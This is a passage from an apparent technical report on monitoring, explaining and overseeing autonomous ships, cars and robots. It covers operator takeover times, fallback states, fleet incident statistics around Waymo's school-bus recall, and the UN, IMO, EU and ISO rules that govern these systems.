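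The explanation is faithful to the planner's calculation because it uses the same costs that determined the choice. But it leaves out the port turn's breach of the rules, which came second in this example. More seriously, the method considers only costs on which the chosen path did better, while a supervisor deciding whether to accept a manoeuvre also needs to know its disadvantages. The explanation also cannot reveal a vessel that the sensors missed. The tests avoided that problem by giving the planner perfect knowledge of the other vessels' positions.

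Four experienced mariners with senior deck-officer certificates each watched four simulated encounters and decided whether to accept the planner's proposal. They rated the explanations useful for understanding the planner but were less sure that the information was enough to make a decision. Their answers also suggested a higher workload. One officer ignored the explanations in the first encounter because the path on the map was clear enough. Another thought the explanations could save time when several ships were involved.

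All four officers accepted the proposals in both encounters with a single vessel. In one of the two encounters with several vessels, three rejected the proposal. They wanted instead to contact the other ships and choose a manoeuvre that broke one of the rules. Experienced officers may well regard that as good seamanship, but the planner could not make radio calls, and its cost function penalised breaking the rules. Explaining the cost function could show the officers which factors determined the proposal, but not what the other crews would agree to.

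The study had no comparison group without explanations, so it does not show that the explanations improved decisions. The officers could also pause and rewind the videos. The simulated vessel was an 8-metre boat capable of 34 knots, which can recover from a bad decision much more easily than a cargo ship. One officer expected the comparisons to be more valuable on large ships for that reason.

In an earlier simulator study, *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2024) tested displays that revealed different parts of a collision-avoidance system's reasoning. Participants preferred the displays that helped them foresee how the situation would develop, but their awareness did not improve uniformly, and the researchers saw a tendency towards passive decisions. These results are a reason for caution, because an officer who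 can follow the system's reasoning may be more inclined to let it carry on, as some drivers are with an automated car.

### Taking over from shore

In *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025) reviewed 100 studies and found that unsafe human actions were concentrated in handovers and emergencies, when supervisors have to step in.

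Estimates of how long a takeover takes vary widely. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) cites a first experiment with highly automated inland vessels, which suggests more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios. For *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, Wróbel, Formela and colleagues asked 47 master mariners about being called to the bridge by a junior officer, which resembles a request from an autonomous ship. The captains estimated they needed 2.9 minutes on average to get there and understand an emergency, and some needed up to ten minutes. In their most stressful cases, they had about eight minutes before it would have been too late.

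These figures come from memory, and an operator already at a desk would not have to climb to the bridge. The captains' view of alarms is more directly relevant to autonomous ships, because on a crewless ship the alarms and explanations would have to replace the junior officer. Of 37 captains who described their most stressful call, 27 said the junior officer's handover had been effective, but only 18 said the bridge alarms had been.

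In the crossing encounter, a captain who took three minutes to respond could still pass 1.7 miles from the other vessel with a 30° turn. If an operator instead had simultaneous alarms from three ships and needed three minutes to understand and act on each, the last ship would turn after nine minutes. If that were own ship, it would still pass at 1.3 miles. Open water therefore leaves room for a slow response, but a harbour may not.

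*Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024) tested much shorter times. Its 32 participants, a mix of navigators and gamers, supervised one or three simulated vessels and had either 20 or 60 seconds to deal with a critical event. In one event the automation handed over control, and in another the participants had to notice the problem themselves. They performed worse with three vessels, with less time, and without a decision support system. Neither group did better overall. Half an hour of passive monitoring bored people more than five minutes did but had only minor effects on performance. A real watch lasts hours, so the boredom result may not hold at sea.

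In a smaller student study, *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface*, 13 participants monitored one, three or six vessels, and the interface did not support adequate awareness of more than one. Each group had only four or five people, so this is weak evidence by itself, but it agrees with the larger experiment. Christensen and colleagues knew of no published demonstration that one operator can reliably supervise several vessels under realistic conditions, yet some companies plan to save money by giving each operator a small fleet.

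### When a ship cannot simply stop

A ship has no brakes, and wind and current keep moving it even after its engines have brought it to a stop, so its fallback must be something it can keep doing safely until help arrives. *Testing of RBAT on Specific Cases of MASS Concepts* (2022), a study for the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA), calls this a minimum risk condition, a temporary state that is as safe as possible. IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* uses the term "fallback state" for a similar idea.

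The EMSA study examines a hypothetical 80-metre container ship that crosses the Oslofjord without a crew. If the ship loses contact with shore, it holds its position until the link returns, which requires working thrusters, a reliable position and electricity. It has two bow and two stern thrusters on separate power supplies, so that one fault cannot disable them all. But its batteries hold only enough for a return trip plus a reserve, and a busy car ferry uses the same route, so it cannot safely wait in the middle of the fjord for long.

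Anchoring takes much less power but depends on the location. The study lists three suitable safe harbours near the route, with depths between 8 and 40 m, while the fjord is up to about 200 m deep along the crossing. A ship that loses its link midway could first hold its position and then go to one of these harbours, if it can still navigate by itself.

Slowing down can be dangerous too. Suppose the westbound vessel in the crossing encounter is the autonomous one, and a lost link makes it slow from 12 to 9 knots. It should have kept its speed, and slowing puts it on a collision course with the northbound ship. The northbound crew should give way, but they may have judged the original gap sufficient. A monitor should therefore recalculate the closest approach for the fallback before starting it. In this case, the vessel would do better to keep its course and speed until the other ship is clear,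 then slow down.

If its propulsion or steering fails, a ship may be unable to manoeuvre. Maritime SA's *International regulations for the prevention of collision at sea (1972)* defines a vessel as "not under command" when exceptional circumstances prevent it from manoeuvring as required. Such a ship shows special lights or shapes so that others keep clear. Losing the link to shore does not by itself put a ship in this category, because the onboard system may still be able to steer.

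Sometimes the right fallback depends on what an object means. A flag on a buoy may indicate divers in the water, but a planner that uses only distances would treat it as a small obstacle. Christensen and colleagues gave vision-language models a camera image with several short, pre-checked paths drawn on the water. The model selected one path or the option to hold position, and a person could take over with a joystick at any time.

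They tested this on 40 harbour scenes with diver flags, people overboard, fires or warning signs. At least 11 people judged the options for each scene. The best model chose an acceptable option in 68% of scenes, compared with 45% for always holding position and 50% for always taking the path furthest to starboard. With so few scenes, the true advantage could be much smaller. In simulations of the ten fire scenes, the model's choices moved the boat an average of only 3.5 m further from the fire after a minute.

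The models were better at describing hazards than at choosing paths. Some gave sensible-sounding advice, such as to slow down, without having recognised the hazard. An operator who read that advice while taking over might assume that the system had recognised it. In five trials on the water, the sequence from alert to human control worked, but a person triggered each alert by hand and the model took about 30 seconds to respond. A boat at 1 knot covers 15 m in that time, while a ship at 12 knots covers 185 m. The ship would need a simpler fallback to keep it safe until the model responded.

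## Recording incidents and monitoring a fleet in service

A monitor on a ship or car checks one machine during one encounter, and some faults are too rare to show up that way. Suppose a self-driving car wrongly passes a stopped school bus once in every 10,000 times it meets one, and it meets five a week. A single car would make the mistake about once in 38 years, and its onboard monitor might not flag the mistake if the car kept a safe distance from everyone. A fleet of 2,000 cars would make it about once a week. To find the pattern, the operator has to collect records from all the vehicles and compare them over weeks or months.

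### What an event recorder stores

A fleet's sensors produce too much data to keep, so vehicles log a few important events all the time and save detailed data only around a trigger, such as a collision. The UN's rules for automated lane keeping already require a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD), which logs when the lane-keeping system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over or begins an emergency manoeuvre. The 2026 draft of a global regulation adds a detailed record around each trigger. A correction from April 2026, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires camera images from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after it.

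Seven seconds of images is enough to cover many crashes. In Tempe, the Uber car first detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, so the images would have covered everything from then on. But seven seconds is too short to record a decision that takes a minute, such as when a car waits beside a bus for a remote worker's advice. If only a collision triggers saving, a car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone saves no images.

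Images also show only what was in front of the cameras, and investigators need to know what the software inferred from it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) for video from at least 30 seconds before each possible violation to 30 seconds after, synchronised with the car's planned path and its predictions for other road users. It also asked for a brief explanation of each decision, with further perception and planning data wherever the video left the behaviour unclear.

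With such data, an investigator can tell whether a car missed a bus's flashing lights or detected them and drove on for another reason. But the data do not show why a network predicted that the bus was about to move. To find out, engineers need the raw sensor readings and the exact software version so they can rerun the network with changed inputs.

### Safety performance indicators and near misses

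A safety performance indicator is a measurement, with a threshold, that tests a claim in the safety case. If the claim is that a company's cars stop for school buses, the indicator could be the number of violations per 10,000 encounters with a stopped bus. Unlike an ordinary performance figure, such as the average waiting time for a ride, an indicator that crosses its threshold gives engineers reason to think that a safety claim is false, even if nobody has been hurt.

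An indicator can also test an assumption about the surroundings. The roundabout function assumes that drivers keep to their lanes, so the operator could count how often drivers leave their lanes in each city.

Near misses are useful because they are much more common than crashes. Engineers might define one as emergency braking, or as passing within a metre of a pedestrian at speed. If a fleet has 100 near misses for every collision, it can collect the same number of events in a hundredth of the distance. But that ratio may change. An update that makes cars brake earlier could remove most of the mild near misses without reducing the rare cases where a car fails to detect someone. Those cases are the hardest to count, because a car that never detected a pedestrian will not log a near miss with one. Operators therefore also need reports from outside the car, such as complaints, police reports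 and other people's cameras.

### Five violations where the claim allows one

Suppose the safety case allows one violation per 10,000 encounters, and the fleet has five in its first 10,000. If the true rate is exactly at the limit and violations are independent, their number K follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1:

P(K = k) = e⁻¹ / k!

The chance of four or fewer is e⁻¹ × (1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/24) = 0.9963, so the chance of five or more is about 0.4%.

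| Violations in 10,000 encounters | Chance if the claim is just true |
|---|---|
| 1 or more | 63% |
| 2 or more | 26% |
| 3 or more | 8% |
| 4 or more | 2% |
| 5 or more | 0.4% |

Two violations would be unremarkable, but five would be so unlikely if the claim were true that the engineers should reopen it, look for a cause and consider restricting the cars in the meantime. The 0.4% is the chance of seeing that many violations if the claim is true, not the chance that the claim is true. A company that tracks 100 independent indicators with a threshold this strict would have a 31% chance of at least one false alarm each time it checked them all. The violations themselves may not be independent. Five cars making the same mistake at one badly lit bus stop are weaker evidence about the rest of the city, though still a good reason to inspect that stop.

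It takes more data to show that a fix works. By the formula used to calculate a test fleet's mileage, the cars would need about 30,000 encounters without a violation to show with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below one in 10,000 encounters.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

In September 2025, some of Waymo's cars began to drive past stopped school buses because of a new fault. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's own account, traces the fault to a software release of 20 August. Waymo had already designed its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users, and the software then treated some cars that were yielding to a school bus as being in the bus's way. Those cars drove on while the bus's red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out.

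Waymo's field monitoring identified the first known case, on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued. On the same date in Atlanta, a Waymo stopped and then drove around the front of a school bus, near students who were getting off. It is unclear whether these were the same event. A media report about the Atlanta incident led the regulator, NHTSA, to open an investigation on 17 October (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). NHTSA knew of only that incident, but thought earlier ones were likely because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

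Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while analysing a rise in such events. On 30 October a company committee decided to issue a fix outside the normal release schedule, and Waymo installed it between 5 and 17 November, eight weeks after the first known case. The company linked 12 citations and no collisions to the fault.

The school district in Austin, Texas, had its own evidence from cameras, which it had put on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. In a letter of 20 November, the district reported 19 illegal passes by Waymo vehicles since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. Five had happened after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that updates were in place. Some cars may not have had the updates yet, so these five do not show that the updates failed.

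The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were getting on and off buses. Waymo refused, according to a district spokesperson quoted in CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo* (2025). On 24 November, Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, cited the district's letter in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025) and asked Waymo whether it planned a recall. Waymo filed one on 10 December, covering 3,067 vehicles that already had the new software.

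### How Waymo checked the fix

The recall report mentions a successful validation before the release but gives no figures. In early December Waymo also tested two cars with seven buses for four hours at an Austin school bus lot. Waymo told The Independent that it had collected data there on "various light patterns and conditions", and that its performance had shown "material improvement" since the update. Such a session can reveal a light pattern that the software does not recognise, but it cannot show that failures are rare. If each car had passed a bus every two minutes, there would have been 240 encounters, and a fault that occurs once in 10,000 encounters would have had about a 2% chance of appearing.

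The district recorded five more violations over the next eight weeks, bringing its total to 24 by mid-January. Excluding holidays, that period had perhaps five school weeks. At the earlier rate of 1.5 a week, five school weeks would produce 7.5 violations on average, and five or fewer would occur by chance about 24% of the time. The Austin count is therefore too small to show whether the fix reduced the rate, even if Waymo's cars met as many buses as before.

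At least one of the later violations had a different cause, a remote worker's mistake. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the board that investigated the Tempe crash, describes a Waymo that stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Because the car had correctly stopped and requested help, a fix that only made cars stop for school buses would not have prevented the violation, and a test of the software alone would not have revealed the problem.

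In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had been adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. This is a serious sign that the problem continued, but it does not show that the fix made no difference, because the period after the fix may have been longer, with more cars meeting more buses. NHTSA had asked Waymo how often each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, which is the number needed to calculate an incident rate. Outsiders cannot calculate that rate because NHTSA treats even the total number of incidents as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo says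 it has had no citations since March, which is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time and a citation usually requires someone to record the violation.

Waymo's fleet monitoring found an early case and the rising rate, and only Waymo had the internal data to identify the cause. But a media report alerted the regulator, and the cameras on Austin's buses, which worked whether or not a car had recognised the bus, provided public evidence that violations continued after the fix. NHTSA also asked how Waymo first learned of each incident, and the answers would show how many its own monitoring had missed.

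Human drivers also pass school buses illegally, with Austin's cameras recording a little over 7,000 violations a year, and five other vehicles passed the bus on 12 January. Waymo's safety board considered human rates before deciding on the recall. But without the number of encounters with school buses, Waymo's 24 violations cannot be compared with those 7,000. Waymo's cars also share their software, so a fault in one release can recur across the fleet until the company removes it.

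### When an update makes old evidence out of date

The rule about not blocking buses had apparently caused no such trouble until Waymo changed the predictions the rule relied on. Waymo's system had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, but the company didn't release the combination of the rule and the changed predictions until August, so it could not have been tested in those miles. Engineers who change one component therefore have to recheck every claim that depends on its output, including claims about situations they did not mean to affect.

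Fleet operators cannot restart their safety record from zero with each software release. Driving another 275 million miles without a death would take Waymo more than 16 months at its recent pace, and the software would change many times before then. Indicators based on frequent events provide evidence about safety much sooner.

Operators can also limit the damage by giving an update to a few cars first, but this slows detection. Suppose the example fleet meets 10,000 stopped buses a week, and an update raises the violation rate to five per 10,000 buses. The operator can expect five violations in the first week if every car has the update, but five violations will take about ten weeks if only a tenth of the cars have it. Waymo's August release reached most of its fleet in mid-September, and the first known violation came shortly afterwards.

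Replaying recorded encounters through new software can reveal a fault before any car uses the software. Engineers could replay thousands of recorded stops for school buses and count how often the new version decides to move off too early. A recorded bus cannot react to the car, so the replay becomes unreliable once the car's movement differs from the recording, but engineers could still see the first wrong decision.

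An update that fixes a fault may cover only the form of it that engineers have seen. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes how six Waymos drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix in April 2026, five of them on one day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars respond to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered construction zones differently, by driving between the cones that closed a lane. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, began updating the software on 16 June and started to return to freeways on 25 June.

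These restrictions reduced the danger while engineers looked for the cause. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that Waymo also added weather restrictions on 20 April, the same day one of its cars drove into a flooded road. In the school bus case, Waymo kept driving during pick-up hours while it developed and installed the fix. It would have lost some rides by pausing during those hours, but the pause would have protected children even if the first diagnosis was incomplete.

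### Warehouses and factories

Warehouse and factory cases with a comparable public record are hard to find because the robots work on private premises, where outsiders have no cameras and the operator may be the only one who counts the mistakes. The same statistical methods would produce results sooner there, however, because encounters accumulate faster. If 200 robots each pass a worker 50 times in a shift, the fleet has 10,000 encounters in one shift, as many as the example cars have in a week. Many of those encounters happen at the same few corners, so they are less independent than encounters spread across a city.

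An operator could count a near miss whenever a worker comes inside a robot's protective separation distance. If the count falls after an update, the robots may be keeping further away from people, or their sensors may be detecting fewer of the people who come close. Fixed cameras above the aisles could show which is happening, much as the cameras on Austin's buses recorded violations independently of Waymo's cars.

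## What regulations and standards require on roads, at sea and in factories

A warehouse operator that puts cameras above its aisles learns about mistakes its robots never recorded. Laws, and the standards that customers and insurers write into contracts, determine whether the operator can be made to look for those mistakes or show the results to a regulator. They can require monitoring a machine while it runs, reporting what happened and explaining why. How effective these requirements are depends on who receives the information and whether anyone can enforce them.

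### Two UN texts with different legal force

On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two texts on automated driving, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. They are similar in content but take legal effect differently. Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries recognise one another's vehicle approvals. According to a notice from the United Nations (2026), it counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the member countries object within six months of 30 July 2026, and it enters into force on the day of its adoption. That period runs until the end of January 2027, so the regulation is not yet in force in early December 2026, although UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave a waiting time of roughly one month.

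Global Technical Regulation No. 26 does not bind any carmaker directly. It belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Under the procedure in NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each member country starts a national process to adopt some or all of the text, and a country that cannot do so explains why to the forum in writing. The law firm Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own rules. China, by contrast, is basing a national regulation on the draft and adding more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a record of the forum's papers and meetings.

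Under the draft that Sidley analysed, the car's driving behaviour "shall not cause a collision", and when a collision is unavoidable the system "shall aim to mitigate its severity". The draft sets no numerical limit on crashes. According to UN News, the car must drive at least as well as a competent human. The manufacturer must argue in a safety case that the car poses no unreasonable risk, and run a safety management system, a set of audited processes for controlling risk from development until after deployment. Authorities then assess the safety case and may demand demonstrations or further tests.

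In March 2026 the drafting group's Japanese co-chair told the forum that the texts rely more on these elements and on in-service reporting than on strict tests with pass/fail criteria. This is sensible for assessing the risk of deaths, which no practical amount of test driving can measure before release. But it leaves much to the assessor's judgment, so two authorities could reach different conclusions from the same safety case. To reduce such differences, the drafters submitted a guidance document on 13 November 2026 that covers, among other things, what evidence a manufacturer should supply (GlobalAutoRegs (2026)).

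### Fallbacks and reports under the UN rules

In the UN rules, a "mitigated risk condition" is the state a car reaches after a fallback. A British paper of September 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), lists reasons for entering it, including a collision, a fault, leaving the operational design domain (ODD), and a user who fails to take over. It also lists open questions, such as how to define the condition, how to assess its risk and what the car must do afterwards. These questions matter in practice. The Waymo that stopped on US 101 and the Cruise car that pulled over in San Francisco both created a new danger through manoeuvres meant to reach a safer state.

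Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council want stricter rules for how a car hands control to a person. Under their proposals, the car would escalate its warnings if the user did not respond, suspend its built-in entertainment when the handover began, and carry out the fallback itself if there was too little time. If it cancelled a handover, it would have to notify the user promptly and give the reason. An explanation as simple as "You did not take the wheel" could meet this requirement, which would apply only to cancelled handovers.

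After deployment, manufacturers must monitor their vehicles, investigate safety-relevant occurrences and report them to the authorities. The reports' usefulness will depend on what counts as an occurrence. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal to count as occurrences any "deviations, degradations, or performance limitations" that affect a car's ability to drive within its declared ODD. A fault that makes cars pass stopped school buses would qualify even if nobody was hurt. However, the proposal would also delete a reference to identified reductions in safety margins, so manufacturers might not report some early signs of trouble.

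The European Commission has tested possible safety performance indicators on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, a study of human drivers. According to the GlobalAutoRegs summary, distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 88%, and time to collision did so with an AUROC of 83%. Such indicators would do little to reveal the school-bus fault, because it can occur without the car coming close to anything. Automated cars may also make mistakes that human drivers rarely make.

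Another British paper found requirements in Regulation No. 185 with no matching instructions for assessing them, and instructions with no matching requirement. If a requirement has no assessment instructions, a manufacturer could neglect it without any authority noticing.

### Opaque driving models and the UN rules

Neither Sidley nor UN News lists a duty to explain individual driving decisions. The draft Sidley describes requires manufacturers to supply information for interpreting the car's recorded data. That information would help an investigator read a label or a time stamp, but it would not show why a network assigned that label.

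The forum has begun to discuss this gap. In October 2026 Japan proposed a review of end-to-end driving systems. The proposal, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists concerns that people can see little of how the model decides, that its behaviour is hard to reproduce, and that investigators may struggle to find the root cause of an accident. Reproducibility is perhaps the easiest to improve, if the recorder keeps the exact inputs and the software version. Japan proposes to identify the issues first and consider amendments later, so specific requirements are probably not coming soon.

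The Netherlands prefers to regulate the company, and has proposed an AI management system that would cover data, model development, testing, changes and operational monitoring. Individual products would not need AI tests, and model updates would not each need a new approval. The forum's AI group treats a retrained model as a new version that needs re-validation and re-assessment, and rules out learning on the road (GlobalAutoRegs). The two positions are compatible if the company re-validates each version and the authority audits how it does so. An audit can still miss a bad update, because a company may follow every step and still not test a situation that the update handles badly. The group's reference document on AI is due in June 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs).

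Britain has looked at approving an automated driving system separately from the vehicle. This would spare a supplier a new assessment for each vehicle type, but the British paper warns that companies might withhold information from each other and that legal responsibility could become unclear. Carmakers already have trouble monitoring networks when suppliers will not reveal how the networks work.

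### Europe's approval rules and the United States

The European Union has had approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 is binding on manufacturers who seek approval under it, and its current consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026, according to the European Commission. A recital provides for a safety management system, criteria for judging the manufacturer's safety concept and simulations, and "relevant in-use data" that the manufacturer must report to approval authorities. The car must detect when it is leaving its operational design domain (ODD) and carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre.

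*A Laboratory on the Road* (Eriksson, 2026) examines how this regulation deals with opacity. Eriksson starts from three kinds described by the researcher Jenna Burrell, which arise from company secrecy, people's lack of technical knowledge and the way learned models work. He adds a fourth, behaviour that emerges only when a vehicle drives in open traffic. Nobody can find this behaviour by inspecting the software, however open the company is.

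Eriksson identifies three ways the regulation responds to uncertainty. Regulators limit the ODD, so the car meets fewer kinds of situation. They test the whole system's behaviour in chosen scenarios instead of examining how each component works. They also continue to monitor vehicles after sale, which removes the boundary between testing and use. Eriksson concludes that approval never resolves the uncertainty and that the public have become subjects of a "continuously extended laboratory".

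The description is convincing, but the criticism needs qualifying because even much stricter rules would leave some uncertainty. No approval system could determine the rate of very rare deaths before cars are on the road. Eriksson's comparison with an experiment supports a stronger criticism. Researchers who test a drug on people need consent, a rule for stopping early and, increasingly, a commitment to publish, whereas pedestrians near an automated car have not consented and the in-use data go to approval authorities. The second response also has a technical weakness, because scenario tests can miss a detector's reliance on something incidental, such as the stripes of a crosswalk.

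The United States relies more on reporting and recalls than on approval. In 2026 NHTSA asked for a three-year renewal of its authority to collect incident reports on automated driving and partial driver assistance, with streamlined duties focused on safety-critical information. It is also updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving and may add chapters on safety cases, remote assistance and continuous monitoring. The comment period runs until at least July 2027. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in February 2026, would give the agency clearer and wider powers.

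### A voluntary code for autonomous ships

The code for autonomous ships, resolution MSC.595(111), has less legal force than the road rules but is more explicit about monitoring and explanation. Its text appears in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026). The resolution invites governments to apply the code to certain cargo ships from 1 July 2026, and the code's provisions use "should" rather than "shall". A country that issues a safety certificate under the code can still inspect the ship against it.

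Each autonomous system should be able to "detect whether its current state of operation meets the ODD", which amounts to a recommendation for an ODD monitor. The code distinguishes the state of one system from the state of the whole ship. If fog puts a ship's cameras outside their ODD but its radar still allows it to sail safely at lower speed, the ship is in a degraded state and can continue. If the radar fails too, the ship has left its operational envelope, the set of conditions in which the whole ship can operate safely. It should then enter a predefined fallback state, with contingency plans for anything worse.

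The fallback provisions are meant to prevent a safety response from creating a new hazard. A fallback should avoid harm to other ships and be testable beforehand, and being in it "should not result in an intolerable risk". Depending on the risk assessment, a ship should have several independent fallbacks available at any time. A ship that always slowed down after losing its link to shore, even when this put it in the path of another vessel, would not meet these provisions.

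Operators should receive an alert when a critical system has left its operational design domain or is about to. Where practicable, each situation should produce only one alert, and the operator should be able to call up its cause. The alert should contain enough information for the operator to understand the consequences and decide what to do. If one workstation shows alerts from several ships, it should be able to sort them by ship and transfer some of the ships to another workstation. These measures address the overload that simulator studies found among people supervising several vessels.

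The human oversight provisions are harder to meet. Operators should be able to "understand and interpret system outputs", check decisions and override the system, and they should have "ample time and sufficient information" to take control. The code does not specify how many minutes this means, and captains' estimates of the time they need vary so widely that "ample" could lead to very different designs. Operators should also "always be able and prepared to take over", which may be unrealistic after hours of passive watching. The code sets no maximum number of ships per operator, but adding a second ship to a centre approved for one may trigger a review.

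Under the software chapter, software should be "transparent and explainable" throughout its working life and in every decision it makes. If "explainable" means giving a faithful reason for every output, no existing method can achieve this for a large neural network. The next sentence in the chapter sets an easier aim, that relevant personnel should have an appropriate understanding of the technology, supported by auditable methods, data sources and documentation. A shipowner could reasonably argue that thorough documents satisfy this aim. The chapter does not mention AI or machine learning, so the same words apply to a rule-based autopilot and a learned detector.

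Ships should also log enough detail to reconstruct their operations completely, including automated decisions, and hand the data to authorities on request. The minimum storage time is only 30 days. Waymo took longer than that to fix its school-bus fault, and a ship that deleted its logs after 30 days could lose its records of the first incidents in a similar pattern before anyone recognised the pattern.

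The IMO plans to collect experience with the voluntary code through a common data template, then make the code mandatory from 1 January 2032. Its road map includes a check on whether the mandatory text is mature enough and whether the date should change.

### Factory machines that must tell operators why

The EU Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, will bind manufacturers who sell robots and other machines in the European Union from 20 January 2027. Under the regulation, machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that work with varying levels of autonomy must stay within their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at all times.

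The machine must also record data on the "safety related decision-making process" of its software-based safety systems. The manufacturer must enable this recording after the machine enters service, and the data must remain available for a year. Their only purpose is to show a national authority, after a reasoned request, that the machine conforms to the regulation. The data could help an accident investigator from that authority, but this provision gives an injured worker no right to them.

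Where relevant, the machine must communicate its planned actions to operators, "such as what it is going to do and why", in a comprehensible way. This is the clearest binding duty to explain in any of the instruments for roads, ships or factories, and the explanation comes before the movement, when it is useful. For example, a stationary arm could tell a worker that it is about to turn left because the next part has arrived. But the text does not require the stated reason to be the true cause. A manufacturer could add a language model that has no connection to the arm's controller and generates plausible explanations, which might satisfy the wording while misleading the worker.

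The term "self-evolving" is also open to dispute. It clearly covers a robot that keeps learning after delivery, but it may not cover a network that engineers train once and then freeze. If it doesn't, these duties would not apply to many of the machine-learning systems now in factories.

A separate monitoring requirement applies to autonomous mobile machinery, such as driverless transporters. A supervisor must be able to receive information from the machine remotely and to stop it, start it or move it to a safe state. The machine must alert the supervisor to dangerous situations that need intervention, and it may not operate while this supervisory function is inactive. Manufacturers who learn that a product presents a risk must inform the national authorities, but the regulation does not require regular fleet reports like those for cars.

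The main industrial robot standard, ISO 10218:2025, includes specific monitoring requirements. Its first part covers the robot, and its second covers the complete application, including the gripper and workspace. It incorporates the earlier specification ISO/TS 15066, including its protective separation distance. A robot that relies on this separation for safety must continuously monitor its distance from people. The standard is voluntary, but manufacturers who follow a standard formally listed by the EU under the Machinery Regulation get a presumption of conformity. ISO 10218 focuses on whether the safety function works and does not require the robot to explain its actions.

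### How far the EU AI Act reaches

The EU AI Act sets general requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires "automatic recording of events". Article 13 requires systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively and stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life.

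These articles have much less effect on cars than their wording suggests, because the Act puts vehicles, marine equipment, trains and aircraft in a group of products to which most of its requirements do not apply directly. When the Commission writes new rules for automated vehicles, it must take the high-risk requirements into account. These include Articles 12 to 14 but not Article 72. That omission matters little for cars, which have their own in-service reporting. Transparency and human oversight are the areas where the Act could add to the vehicle rules, but only if the Commission turns the general wording into specific requirements.

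Amendments in 2026 also delayed the Act's high-risk duties. For the uses listed in Annex III, which include safety components in the management of road traffic, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. For AI in regulated products, they apply from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. The Act originally applied directly to machinery, but the European Parliament and the Council removed this direct application in their May 2026 agreement on the amendments and gave the Commission the power to add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation.

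A robot maker will therefore mainly follow the Machinery Regulation and a carmaker the vehicle rules, while the Act applies directly to systems such as a learned controller for traffic signals. Article 86 of the Act also gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation. This right does not cover automated cars or traffic management, so a pedestrian hit by an automated car cannot use it to find out why.

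### Standards for learned components

Laws leave many technical choices open, and companies use standards to make them. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, from requirements and training data to measures during operation. UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers the safety case for a whole autonomous product and lists in detail the topics the case has to address. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a technical report on AI in functional safety across industries, classifies uses of AI by their influence on a safety function, and AI technologies by how far engineers can assess them with existing safety standards. Work on a more detailed specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, builds on that report.

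Suppose a car's pedestrian detector performs badly when the sun is low. An engineer following ISO/PAS 8800 would trace the weakness to the training data or the model, correct it, and plan a safeguard for use on the road, such as a monitor that detects glare. An assessor using UL 4600 would check whether the safety case covers low sun and which safety performance indicator would show that the problem had returned. An engineer using TR 5469 would note that the detector's neural network directly affects a safety function and that ordinary software standards do not fully cover it, then look for extra protection, such as a conventional component that supervises the network.

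Under all three standards, explanation is at most evidence or a property to consider, and it cannot replace a working safety function. None requires a car to explain its decisions to passengers. The standards are voluntary, so their force comes from contracts, courts that treat them as a sign of reasonable care, and regulators who accept them as part of a safety case.

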